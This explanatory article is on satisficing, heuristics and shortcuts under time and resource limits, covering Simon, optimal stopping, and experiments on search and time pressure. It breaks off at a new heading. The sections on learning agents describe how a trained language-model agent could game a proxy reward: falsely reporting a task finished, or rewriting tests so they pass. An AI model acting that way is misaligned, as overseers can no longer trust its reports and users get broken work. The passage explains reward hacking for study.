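# Why limits on time and resources lead people and learning agents to satisfice and take shortcuts

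## What satisficing and shortcuts are

Satisficing means setting a standard, searching until an option meets it, and taking that option. Economists and psychologists contrast it with optimizing, which means choosing the available option that scores highest on a stated objective. A shortcut is a way to get the result that someone rewards or checks with less time or effort, whether or not it achieves what that person intended. Both are common when an agent has to act before it has finished searching, thinking or checking. The agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program that has learned its behaviour by trial and error. Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited information, time and computing power make decisions.

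### Four responses to one limit

Suppose a programmer has one hour to fix a fault in an online shop that makes some invoices wrong by a few cents. The shop has automatic tests that run its code on example orders and compare the totals with the correct ones, and two of these tests fail. When the hour is over, her manager will check only whether all the tests pass.

She might decide that any repair will do if it gets every total right and does not noticeably slow the checkout, then try the repairs she can think of in turn and keep the first that qualifies. A cleaner one probably exists, but she does not look for it. This is satisficing, and the standard she set is her aspiration level.

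Or she might change how she looks for the fault. Following an order through the code line by line is thorough, but it is quicker to open the record of recent changes and undo the last one that touched invoices, assuming that new faults usually come from new code. That is a heuristic, a quick decision method that ignores part of the available information. Her standard can stay as high as before, and if the guess is right, the repair may be as good as one found by the slower method.

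She could also leave part of the job undone. She might repair domestic orders and put off orders in foreign currencies, which no test covers, or repair everything but skip the review by a colleague that company rules require. If she mentions the omission, the manager knows he is getting less than he asked for. She has cut a corner if she keeps quiet about it and the missing part was required but poorly checked.

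She can also make the tests pass without fixing the fault, by writing a few lines that recognise the two example orders in the failing tests and return the totals those tests expect. Every test then passes, but customers still get wrong invoices.

The manager may see the same screen in all four cases, but one difference is what the programmer would do with a second hour. If she had settled for a good-enough fix, she would have no use for the hour unless the extra time led her to raise her standard. If she had done the quick search, she could trace the fault properly and check her guess. If she had put off the foreign orders, she would do them then. If she had written the special case for the tests, she would do nothing more as long as she cared only about the screen. In practice people mix these responses, and could easily use three of them in a single hour.

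### What Simon proposed

The theory that people settle for a good-enough option comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* criticized the "economic man" of traditional economics, a chooser with ample knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences and the computing skill to find the best course open to him. Simon described three rules such a chooser might follow. He could pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad, or the action *a* with the highest expected value, Σ *P*ₐ(*s*)*V*(*s*), where *V*(*s*) is the value of outcome *s* and *P*ₐ(*s*) is the probability that *a* leads to it. If each action had one known outcome, he could pick the action with the best outcome. All three rules need a definite value for each possible outcome and a complete ranking of those values, and the expected-value rule also needs all the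 probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or can do, these computations in choices of any complexity. His own alternative also had little evidence behind it, and he said openly that it rested on "casual empiricism".

Simon's main simplification was to let *V*(*s*) take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The chooser first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an action whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. This function rates $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though any seller would prefer $25,000. Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He added that where extra money brings less and less extra satisfaction, a function with a single step can be a fair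 approximation to the true one.

Chess shows how much work the simplification can save. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, not necessarily the best move. By a rough estimate, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two middle-game positions he worked through. He noted that the method helps only if enough of the won positions are recognisable as won.

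The two-valued scheme also works when goals have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum *k*ᵢ for each and accept any job with *V*ᵢ ≥ *k*ᵢ on all three, without deciding how much salary a mild winter is worth.

If several options meet the standard, the chooser takes the first of them he examines, so the choice depends on the order of the search. In the house sale the buyers fix that order, but Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict it in chess. To explain what happens when no option meets the standard, he proposed that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so that sooner or later something qualifies. The chooser can instead keep the standard and widen the search, and Simon described an agent that tends to do this as more persistent. An appendix calculates the best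 acceptance price for a house seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers, which is a problem in the theory of when to stop searching. Simon doubted that real sellers have that knowledge. He expected them to start with a high acceptance price, watch the offers and adjust it.

Simon's 1955 paper, which dealt with the limits of the chooser, never uses the word "satisfice". He introduced the term a year later in a follow-up article in *Psychological Review* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022, *Satisficing*). That article turned to the environment and showed how an organism with very limited cognitive powers could keep itself alive by a satisficing strategy that suited its surroundings. A crude rule can be enough if the environment is laid out in the right way. Simon himself noticed that his account resembled the robots of Grey Walter, simple machines that moved about on their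 own (Miłkowski, 2016, *Models of Environment*). Decades later, he compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the computing powers of the actor.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) observe in *Bounding rationality to the world* that Simon was clearer about what he opposed than about what he proposed, and his readers interpreted bounded rationality in different ways. Many economists took it to mean optimizing while accounting for the time and money spent on search. On this reading, a person buying a used car stops looking once the benefit of another look no longer justifies the time and money it would take. Many psychologists took bounded rationality to mean a catalogue of human errors. Todd and Gigerenzer themselves study heuristics that work because they fit their environment. Simon objected to the economists' reading, with good reason. To compute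 the ideal moment to stop, the car buyer must foresee what further search would turn up, how much time and money it would take, and what he would miss in the meantime, so a theory meant to require less of the chooser ends up requiring more.

The standard defence is that people need not perform the calculation. The economist Milton Friedman held that a model may treat them *as if* they did, provided its predictions are accurate enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* contrasts this with Simon's approach, which requires specifying how the agent searches, when it stops and how it combines what it has found. Friedman's approach is fine for some purposes, but it is a poor guide to shortcuts. Two agents can make the same choice by different processes and then choose differently when circumstances change, as in the programmer's second hour.

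### Two routes, and one word for both

*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), describes two ways to satisfice. A decision maker can find the exact optimum for a simplified world, or an acceptable solution for a more realistic one. Simon's example of the first came from his own work on factories. A company facing uncertain orders can keep production and employment steady by paying to hold stocks of finished goods, but the best balance of costs is generally very hard to compute. Simon and his colleagues assumed that all the costs were quadratic, which makes the best decision rule linear and easy to compute. The company then needs only the expected value of future sales, not the whole probability distribution. The resulting decision is optimal for a firm with quadratic costs, but at best satisfactory for the real firm.

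Satisficing in the 1955 sense takes the other route, which is to keep more of the real problem and accept a solution that is good enough. Simon thought neither route was better in general. The programmer could assume that every order is in one currency and work out the best possible repair, or she could find a passable repair for orders as they actually come in. People also combine the two routes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, designers of machine-learning systems often optimize one metric, such as a classifier's accuracy, and only set thresholds for others, such as its running time.

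The factory example has no aspiration level. By 1978 the meaning of "satisficing" had broadened, and Artinger and colleagues trace how it came to cover any decision that does not optimize, a meaning they could not find in Simon's early writings. Under that broad meaning, all four of the programmer's responses would count as satisficing, including the faked repair. The narrow meaning, searching until an option meets a preset standard, distinguishes between them.

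The lecture also describes a procedure that more closely resembles the faked repair. When people cannot connect a large, abstract goal with particular actions, they replace it with a tangible subgoal whose achievement they can observe and measure. Simon had met the problem in 1930s Milwaukee, where two city agencies ran the playgrounds together and kept quarrelling over money. Nobody could measure what a dollar of maintenance or supervision did for the recreation programme as a whole. The public works administrator judged a playground as a green space, and the recreation administrator judged it as a place for children to play under adult guidance. Such substitution is often unavoidable, and it is usually harmless as long as meeting the subgoal, such as "all tests pass", also advances the goal.

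### Two kinds of pressure

People would say that the programmer is under pressure, but the phrase combines scarcity with optimization pressure. Scarcity here means that she has an hour and a thorough job would take longer. Optimization pressure is how strongly training, selection or incentives favour higher scores on a measured objective.

Time pressure and optimization pressure can each exist without the other. A company might give its programmers all the time they want and each year promote those with the most passing tests. If special cases pass the tests as well as repairs do, and are easier to write, programmers who write special cases will tend to rise. This can happen without anyone setting out to cheat, because the promotions favour the habit wherever it came from. A volunteer with one free hour whose work nobody scores, by contrast, is short of time but under no optimization pressure.

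Scarcity can lead to faked repairs as well as good-enough fixes, quick methods and unfinished work. When an hour is too short for an honest repair, the special case may be the only way to pass every test. Optimization pressure can also lead to more than faked repairs, since a bonus for every fault closed rewards skipping the review even on a quiet afternoon. It is therefore an open question which of these four responses scarcity produces, which optimization pressure produces, and by what mechanism.

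### Agents that learn

The question about mechanism is hardest for agents whose behaviour nobody wrote out line by line. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives a description of its situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. The rule that links situations to actions is the policy, π(*a*|*s*), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one game or one attempt at a repair. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total reward of an episode,

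E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …],

where *r*₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Designers can rarely express what they want as a number, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for it. For example, they might reward tests passed instead of faults repaired. Training then applies optimization pressure almost entirely toward raising the proxy. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the program scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose.

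Time and resources can be scarce during training or during use. If designers end every training episode after 200 steps, a plan that would be rewarded only at step 300 is never reinforced, and the policy adapts to the limit. During use, the policy is usually fixed. If someone then halves the time available, the program can adjust in advance only if its input includes the time left and training has produced a policy that responds to that information. A person, by contrast, can make a new plan when she is told she has half an hour. A trained program may also rush even when it has no time limit, because its training episodes were short.

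A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model produces text one token at a time. It becomes a language-model agent when other software runs some of its output as commands, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the results to the text for the model to continue from. Developers train these models on large collections of text and then often by reinforcement learning, where an episode might be a programming task and the reward might depend on the test results.

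Such an agent's token budget, the limit on how much text the model may produce or hold while working on a task, is its closest equivalent to the programmer's hour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this uses the same budget, so longer reasoning leaves less room for the work itself. The agent's instructions may state the limit, or the text may just be cut off when it reaches the limit. The limit can change what the agent does before reaching it only if the agent has some information about it.

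Such an agent, given the shop's code, the two failing tests and 50,000 tokens, can do everything the programmer could. It can stop at the first repair that meets the stated requirements, or search the files for the word "invoice" instead of reading them through. It can also report that it has finished when it hasn't touched the foreign orders, or rewrite the two tests so that they pass.

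## When to stop searching

A satisficer's results depend on how high she sets her standard. If it is too low, she misses better options that she could easily have found, and if it is too high, the search takes more time and resources than its result is worth. Someone who knows how good the options tend to be, and the time and resources needed to examine each one, can calculate the best standard exactly. The method comes from optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics that deals with when to end a series of observations.

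### The cost of one more look

Suppose a buyer views flats one at a time. Each flat has a value *x* to her, independent of the others, and she knows the distribution of these values, with density *f*(*x*). Every viewing costs her *c*, in the same units as the values, and she can go back to any flat she has seen. If the best flat so far is worth *y*, another viewing helps only when the new flat is worth more than *y*. Her expected gain from it is

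∫(*x* − *y*)*f*(*x*)d*x*, over all *x* above *y*.

The better the flat she already has, the smaller this gain. At some value *R* the gain exactly equals the cost:

*c* = ∫(*x* − *R*)*f*(*x*)d*x*, over all *x* above *R*.

She should keep looking until her best flat is worth more than *R*, which economists call the reservation value.

The equation compares the cost with the gain from only one further viewing, although she might want to plan for several. Dean, in *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, works backwards to show why this is enough. With one flat left, she views it only if her best so far is below *R*. With two left and a best below *R*, she views the next one, because seeing just one more and then stopping is already worth the cost. With two left and a best above *R*, the next viewing is not worth the cost by itself, and it cannot make the last one worthwhile, because her best flat never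 gets worse. The same argument applies to any number of flats, so *R* does not depend on how many remain.

If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the integral is (1 − *R*)²/2, which gives

*R* = 1 − √(2*c*).

A cost of 0.02 per viewing gives *R* = 0.8. One flat in five is that good, so with plenty of flats on the market she needs about five viewings on average. A cost of 0.08 gives *R* = 0.6 and about 2.5 viewings, so quadrupling the cost halves the average number of viewings. At the lower cost, she gets a flat worth 0.9 on average and spends an average of 0.1 on viewings, which leaves her 0.8. This equals *R* because she is indifferent between taking a flat worth *R* and continuing to search, so the search is worth *R* to her.

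She does not need to get the standard exactly right. At a cost of 0.02 per viewing, a standard of 0.7 leaves her with 0.783 on average, close to the best possible 0.8. A standard of 0.9 leaves her with only 0.75, because she needs ten viewings on average to meet it. The best standard also depends on how much the flats vary. If every flat were worth between 0.4 and 0.6, the average would be the same as before, but *R* would fall to about 0.51, since no flat could be much better than the one she has.

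### When a refused offer is gone

The seller in Simon's house example cannot go back to a buyer she has turned away. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026) traces the study of optimal stopping to a problem of this kind, in which a player draws lottery tickets from an urn and must decide when to stop. The mathematician Arthur Cayley posed the problem and solved it for tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 by working backward from the last draw.

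The same method works for a seller with a deadline. Suppose that she loses nothing by waiting, that offers are uniform between 0 and 1, and that she knows how many will come and must take the last one if she reaches it. With one offer still to come, she can expect 0.5 from waiting, so she should accept the present offer if it is above 0.5. With two still to come, the next offer has an even chance of exceeding 0.5, and if it does, it averages 0.75. Otherwise she rejects it and expects 0.5 from the last. Her threshold is therefore ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625. In general, if the threshold is *v* with some number of offers to come, it is (1 + *v*²)/2 with one more. With three offers to come, it is 0.695.

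So her standard falls from 0.695 to 0.625 to 0.5, and she will accept any last offer. She knew the distribution from the start, so she isn't lowering her standard because she has learned something discouraging. The deadline alone doesn't explain the fall either. The lecture notes *1B Optimal Stopping* compare this seller with one who can collect offers and return to the best. The best policy for both is a threshold, but the second seller only has to compare stopping now with waiting for one more offer, as the flat buyer does. The standard falls when a seller loses any offer she refuses and is running out of chances to replace it.

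Real sellers rarely know how many offers will come. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) models offers as arriving at random moments at a steady average rate, which turns the step-by-step calculation into a differential equation. If offers are again uniform and an unsold house is worth nothing, the threshold is *m*/(*m* + 2), where *m* is the number of offers the seller can expect before the deadline. The threshold is 0.6 for three expected offers, 0.5 for two and 0.33 for one. These thresholds are lower than before because there may be no further offer.

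### An experiment with sums

To find out whether people search like this, an experimenter has to know which option is best and what the participant thought of the options during the search. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) met the first requirement by making each option an amount of money, written as arithmetic in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". A larger amount is always better, but working out each amount takes effort. The lists held 10, 20 or 40 options, each with either 3 or 7 additions and subtractions. The experimenters drew the values from a distribution with a mean of about $4 and showed participants its graph, so participants knew the distribution, as the formula requires.

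In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of what they could have had. The miss rate rose from 7% with 10 simple options to 65% with 40 complex ones, and the average amount they gave up rose from $0.41 to $7.12.

People could have failed because they stopped early or because they went through the whole list and added badly. To tell these apart, a second experiment, with 76 participants, recorded provisional choices. Participants could change their selection at any time during a 120-second round, and they were paid for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. This gave them a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected at all times.

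Most switches went from a lower to a higher value, as expected if people evaluate each option fully before moving on to the next. For 68 of the 76 participants, this pattern was clearly stronger than random clicking would produce. Caplin and colleagues estimated, for each type of list, the value above which participants tended to stop. A single fixed threshold correctly classified about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the options were simple and about 78% when they were complex, compared with 50% by chance. A self-imposed time limit fits less well, because people who found a valuable option early also stopped early. Arithmetic errors do not explain the results. Simulated participants who examined every option, with errors large enough to match people's choices as closely as possible, missed the best of 40 complex options 44% of the time, while real participants missed it 81% of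 the time.

The students in the first experiment had also clicked on provisional choices, though nobody paid them for it, so the same method gives stopping levels for them:

| Options | Operations in each | Missed the best | Average loss | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $0.41 | $10.05 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $1.69 | $8.41 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $1.10 | $11.73 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $4.00 | $8.39 |
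| 40 | 3 | 29% | $2.30 | $16.38 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $7.12 | $10.39 |

The failure rates of 7% to 65% come from the first experiment, which had no time limit. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, summarise the work as a finding about people under a time constraint, which is true of the second experiment. To measure the effect of a limit, Caplin and colleagues gave 29 other students the first task with two minutes per round and paid nothing for a round they did not finish in time. The average failure rate over the six types of list was 34% without a limit, 40% with one, and 44% in the experiment with provisional choices. Time pressure made the choices somewhat worse, but people without a limit still gave up early, presumably because adding up forty sums is tedious.

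Participants' final choices also depended on where they started. About half the people in the second experiment worked down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In another experiment that mixed easy and hard sums, people tended to try the easy ones first.

### Asking people for their standard

Caplin and colleagues inferred people's standards from when they stopped searching, whereas Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016), in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, asked people to state them. In each of 36 decisions, 298 students at Luiss University in Rome divided an endowment between a safe bond and a risky asset that paid off in a boom and lost everything in a slump. The result set their chance of winning €14 rather than €4. In two of the four versions, participants also had to state the chance they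 aspired to in each scenario. They received exactly that chance if their investment reached it, and no chance of the €14 if it fell short.

For example, with an endowment of 2 and a bond that repays 0.4 per unit, investing about 0.14 in the risky asset makes the €14 certain in a boom and leaves a 75% chance of it in a slump. Someone who aspires to 100% and 60% can meet both standards, but her slump target is 15 percentage points lower than it needs to be. Someone who aspires to 100% and 80% will miss at least one, because no investment achieves both. With this design, researchers can tell whether people meet their standards and whether they set good ones, which they couldn't do from a stopping point alone. Di Cagno and colleagues expected participants to learn to meet their aspirations but, at least at first, to set them lower than necessary.

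The payment rule gives people a reason to take the question seriously, but it also makes the stated aspiration part of the bet, so it may differ from the standard they would have used if nobody had asked. Participants could also use a slider to see the consequences of different investments, so the experiment tests how people set standards but provides little evidence about when they stop looking.

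### Whether satisficing is optimizing with search costs

The flat buyer satisfices, and she gets the best result net of costs. Seeing someone stop at a threshold therefore cannot refute the economists who treat satisficing as optimizing with search costs, because the optimal rule is also a threshold. The two accounts differ on what should make the threshold change.

The optimal rule predicts that people will settle for less when the sums are harder, because evaluating them takes more effort, and they did in lists of every length. The rule also predicts that the length of the list will make no difference, but for simple options the stopping level rose from $10.05 with 10 options to $16.38 with 40. For someone who cares only about expected money, stopping at $10.05 is right if evaluating an option costs her about 32 cents, and stopping at $16.38 is right if it costs about 6 cents, yet the sums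 were equally hard in both cases. An economist could suppose that the cost fell for some other reason, but the theory no longer predicts anything if the cost can be set to whatever value fits.

The optimal rule also fails to describe what the students did in the experiment with provisional choices. As a round went on, further search became less likely to affect the payment, so the students should have lowered their standard. Caplin and colleagues found no good evidence that they did. The researchers suggest that people may satisfice for Simon's original reason, which is that it works tolerably well as a rule of thumb in many settings. Outside the laboratory, a longer list is often worth exploring just to learn what is available, and the students may have kept that habit even though they had seen the distribution.

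Other studies have mixed results. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule with features of both optimal search and satisficing. Artinger and colleagues describe another eye-tracking study, in which shoppers choosing instant noodles behaved much more as if they had a separate minimum for each attribute than as if they were maximizing one overall utility. But the shoppers kept checking for a while after finding an acceptable packet. Sandorf and colleagues report that when Sandorf and Campbell tested 944 possible satisficing rules on survey answers, only a minority of respondents fitted any of them.

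The dispute is deeper when nobody knows the distribution. Artinger and colleagues distinguish risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where people cannot even list everything that might happen. Under risk, a satisficer can at best match the optimal rule. Under uncertainty, there is no *f*(*x*) to put into the equation. An optimizer can start from a guess at the distribution and revise it with every offer, but then Simon's objection about the extra calculation applies, and deciding how to decide also takes time and effort.

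The guess can also be worse than a crude rule. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts: the square of its bias, its variance, and noise that no method can remove. Bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over many possible samples. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next. A seller who estimates a whole distribution from her first four offers may have little bias, but another four offers could have given her a very different threshold. A simpler rule can have a lower total error because it has less to estimate. Artinger and colleagues support this with cases such as the hiatus heuristic, which predicts that customers will buy again if they have bought within a set number of days. Across 60 data sets, it predicted future events better than far more complex methods.

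That is good evidence for simple rules but only indirect evidence for satisficing. The hiatus heuristic has a cut-off, but it does not involve searching through options until one is good enough. The advantage of simple rules also tends to disappear with more data, and people who practise a search task come close to the optimal stopping rule.

New York taxi drivers are a better test, because they decide every day when to stop. An early study suggested that drivers go home once they reach an income target, which would make them stop too soon on good days. Stopping then is a mistake only if the driver can tell that the next hour will be good too. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs found that hourly earnings were barely predictable, and that fixed targets for hours or income predicted the end of most drivers' shifts better than two models based on utility. Satisficing with the right standard is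 therefore optimizing when the distribution is known, but a different procedure when it is unknown. The students doing sums seem to have used that procedure even where they could have done better.

### Setting a standard without knowing the odds

Someone who knows nothing in advance about how good the options are can still use the first few to set a standard. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, can only rank them against each other, and cannot call anyone back. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, she should reject the first 37% and then take the first one who beats all of them. Under that goal, hiring the second-best candidate counts as no better than hiring the worst. If she wants a good candidate on average, she should start choosing sooner, which may be why people in experiments search less than they would under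 the 37% rule.

Artinger and colleagues make the adjustment that Simon expected of house sellers a definite procedure: if no offer reaches the aspiration level within a fixed period, change the level by a fixed amount and keep searching. In a study of the online used-car market, nearly all the dealers started with a high price and cut it at regular intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. A standard economic model reproduced the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but the simple procedure also predicted how the price of an individual car changed. It explains why two almost identical cars on one lot can have different prices if one has been there longer. The dealers did not calculate an optimum, but their rules suited local conditions. They waited less time before each cut where there were more people and more competing dealers, because there they could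 tell sooner that an unsold car was overpriced.

Standards can also go up. In a model by the economist Reinhard Selten, a chooser sets a separate aspiration level for each attribute and adjusts these levels as she searches. After each option, she either lowers a level that the option failed to meet or raises one that it met, in an order set by her priorities. She stops when she can't raise any level further, and takes the option that meets them all. Firms adjust their targets in a similar way, using their own past results, their earlier targets and other firms' results. A study of news magazines found that they mostly used their own past performance, but used their competitors' results when they were close to bankruptcy.

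Standard models of job search imply that the lowest wage a person will accept stays constant, but Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, note strong evidence that it falls as the search goes on. The job seeker may have a deadline, or she may have learned that wages are lower than she thought. Her savings may also be running out, which can change the risks she is willing to take. The offers she has already refused help distinguish the first two causes. If she has a deadline and knows the distribution of wages, those offers don't affect the lowest wage she will accept, which falls as the deadline approaches. If she is still learning what the market pays, a run of poor offers lowers it, and one surprisingly good offer can raise it again.

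## Choosing a quicker method under time pressure

A flat buyer who can value each flat at a glance only has to decide when to stop looking. Suppose instead she has the details of eight flats, each described by price, size, journey to work and five other features, and the estate agent wants an answer in ten minutes. She no longer needs to search, but she may not have time to weigh 64 facts against each other.

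Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, distinguished three ways to cope with time pressure. Someone choosing a flat can accelerate, reading and comparing as before but faster. She can filter, looking only at the facts that matter most to her. Or she can change her strategy. She might stop scoring each flat and strike out every flat above a certain price, then every flat with a long journey, and so on until one is left. Filtering and changing strategy overlap, because most quick strategies also ignore some facts. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know the order in which the person reads the facts as well as what she chooses.

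### How accuracy depends on time

Some apparent acceleration comes from answering on less evidence. Psychologists model this as a running total of evidence that moves until it reaches a bound. Suppose someone must decide whether a crowd of dots on a screen is drifting left or right. Each moment brings a little evidence, some of it misleading. The total starts at zero and moves toward the correct answer at an average rate *v*, the drift, while random noise of size *s* pushes it back and forth. She answers correctly if the total reaches +*a* first and wrongly if it reaches −*a* first. The bound *a* works like an aspiration level for the evidence behind an answer.

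A total of *x* favours one answer over the other by odds of exp(2*vx*/*s*²) to 1. When she answers, the odds that she is right are therefore exp(2*va*/*s*²) to 1, which gives

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²)).

Her average final total must equal the drift multiplied by the average time. Because the final total is +*a* when she is right and −*a* when she is wrong, this gives

mean time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*s*²),

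where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With *v* = *s* = 1, the results are:

| Bound *a* | Odds of being right | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% | 2.99 |
| 2 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.23 |

Cutting the mean time from 2.99 to 1.93 lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. A further cut to 0.76 lowers it by 10 points, and a cut from there to 0.23 lowers it by another 15, although that saves only about half a unit of time. The first cuts have little effect because someone with odds of 55 to 1 makes so few errors that more evidence can't prevent many. For very short times, accuracy is roughly ½ + (*v*/2*s*)√*T*, where *T* is the mean time. A square root is steepest near zero, so the same cut in time lowers accuracy most when someone is already deciding quickly.

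In this model, acceleration in the strict sense does not reduce accuracy. If she takes in evidence twice as fast, *v* and *s*² both double, and she is just as accurate in half the time. Someone who had lowered her bound instead could have the same average response time, but would make more errors.

The model suits quick judgements in which the same kind of evidence keeps arriving. But the flat buyer has to take several different steps, and her result depends on which ones she has finished when the ten minutes are up.

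### Counting mental steps

Payne and colleagues simulated decisions of this kind by breaking ten strategies into elementary steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding, multiplying and eliminating an option. They measured effort by the number of steps and set time limits by capping the steps at 150, 100 or 50. Each problem had two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes, with values drawn at random between 0 and 1,000.

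The benchmark was weighted adding, which multiplies each value by the importance of its attribute, adds up the results for each option and picks the highest total. The researchers set its result without a limit at 100% and the result of a random choice at 0%. They compared it with quicker strategies, including these:

- Equal-weight adding leaves out the multiplication and treats all attributes as equally important.
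- The lexicographic rule picks the option that is best on the most important attribute, and uses other attributes only to break ties.
- Elimination by aspects removes every option below a cut-off on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next attribute, until one option remains.
- Satisficing accepts the first option that meets a minimum on every attribute.

The table gives their accuracy in problems where some options could be worse than another on every attribute.

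| Strategy | Average steps without a limit | Unequal weights: 150 / 100 / 50 steps | Similar weights: 150 / 100 / 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 160 | 91% / 80% / 28% | 91% / 80% / 28% |
| Equal-weight adding | 85 | 66% / 65% / 55% | 88% / 82% / 72% |
| Lexicographic rule | 60 | 90% / 90% / 59% | 70% / 69% / 47% |
| Elimination by aspects | 87–88 | 76% / 73% / 65% | 70% / 68% / 49% |
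| Satisficing | 49 | 32% / 34% / 23% | 38% / 34% / 30% |

Weighted adding loses the most because it finishes with one option before it starts on the next. With eight options and eight attributes, it takes about 400 steps, or 50 per option. At the tightest limit, the flat buyer would have scored only one flat and would have to take it as the best so far. The lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects start by checking all the options on the most important attribute. If the steps run out, the simulation picks at random among the remaining options, but by then the rule has often eliminated some of the bad ones. Payne and colleagues concluded that under severe time pressure, a rough look at every option is better than a careful look at a few.

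Equal-weight adding is an exception to that advice in their own results. It also goes option by option, but with similar weights it was the most accurate of all ten strategies at 50 steps, because treating the attributes as equally important is then nearly correct. A combined strategy eliminates options until at most three remain, then uses weighted adding. It scored around 80% at 100 steps with either kind of weights, but less than 50% at 50 steps.

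Satisficing lost little accuracy when time was cut, but its accuracy was low to begin with. The researchers set the minimum acceptable score at 300 out of 1,000 for every attribute, regardless of the number of options. This was the best of the three levels they tried, but adjusting the minimum to each problem might have worked better. When they removed every option that was worse than another on all attributes, satisficing's accuracy fell to between 3% and 7%, even without a time limit.

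The simulation assumes that every step takes the same time and that choosing a strategy takes none. Both simplifications matter for people. Theories of strategy selection need to explain how a person could choose a strategy without using up the time she hopes to save.

### Fifteen seconds to choose a gamble

To test whether people adapt in this way, Payne and colleagues asked 16 Duke University students to choose among sets of four gambles. Each gamble paid between one cent and $9.99, depending on which of four outcomes occurred, and each outcome had the same probability across all four gambles. Boxes on a computer screen hid the amounts and probabilities. Students could open one box at a time by pointing at it with a mouse, and the software recorded the order in which they opened the boxes and the time they spent on each. Every student made 40 choices in random order, half with no time limit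 and half with a limit of 15 seconds. At the end, the researchers played one of the chosen gambles for real money.

The students sped up, cutting the time per box from 0.67 to 0.49 seconds. They also opened fewer boxes, 16.7 instead of 35, and were slightly more selective, spending 40% of their time on the most likely outcome instead of 37%.

The evidence for a change of strategy is weaker. The researchers measured strategy with an index that runs from +1, for someone who always moves between boxes of the same gamble, to −1, for someone who always compares different gambles on the same outcome. The index fell from −0.22 without time pressure to −0.28 with it, a change that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Under time pressure, the students also divided their time more unevenly among the outcomes, as they would with a rule like elimination by aspects, and this difference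 was significant. But the tests drew on some 640 decisions by only 16 people, so the results are better evidence about these students than about people in general.

The index changed much more, from −0.12 to −0.37, when one outcome was far more likely than the others. In the simulation, comparing gambles on that outcome works better in this case, with or without a time limit. The students therefore adapted their strategy to the gambles more clearly than to the time limit.

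They also learned quickly. On the same scale as in the simulation, their accuracy in the first half of the session was 63% without a limit and 33% with one. In the second half it was 61% and 63%, so the limit no longer lowered their accuracy.

In another experiment, ten students had 25 seconds instead of 15. They worked faster and showed marginal signs of filtering, but did not change the order in which they compared the gambles. Payne and colleagues suggested that people first speed up, then filter, and change strategy only when that is not enough. This is plausible, but it is based on comparing two small groups, and nobody tightened the limit step by step for the same people.

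A strict time limit also makes it hard to tell whether people changed strategy deliberately or were interrupted. Someone who starts to weigh everything but runs out of time after reading the main attribute can look like someone who planned to read only that. Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008), in *Inferences under time pressure*, addressed this with three experiments in which people looked up information on a computer before making inferences. In some conditions, each choice had a time limit. In others, being slow carried an opportunity cost, so people could finish a thorough comparison but had a reason not to. Under high pressure of either kind, a lexicographic rule predicted people's inferences best, whereas under low pressure a model that weighted and added all the information did. The opportunity-cost result is better evidence that people choose to simplify, although the model that predicts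 a group best need not describe everyone in it.

A quick method can also give a wrong answer to an easy question. In *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases*, Windschitl and Krizan (2005) asked people how likely they were to win imaginary raffles in which several players held tickets. Someone with 10 of 40 tickets has a 25% chance whether her three rivals hold 10 each or one of them holds 28. Comparing her tickets with her strongest rival's is quicker than working out the total, but it makes her chances look worse in the second raffle. Time pressure made people rely more on such comparisons, and their judgements departed from the correct probabilities.

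### When ignoring information improves the answer

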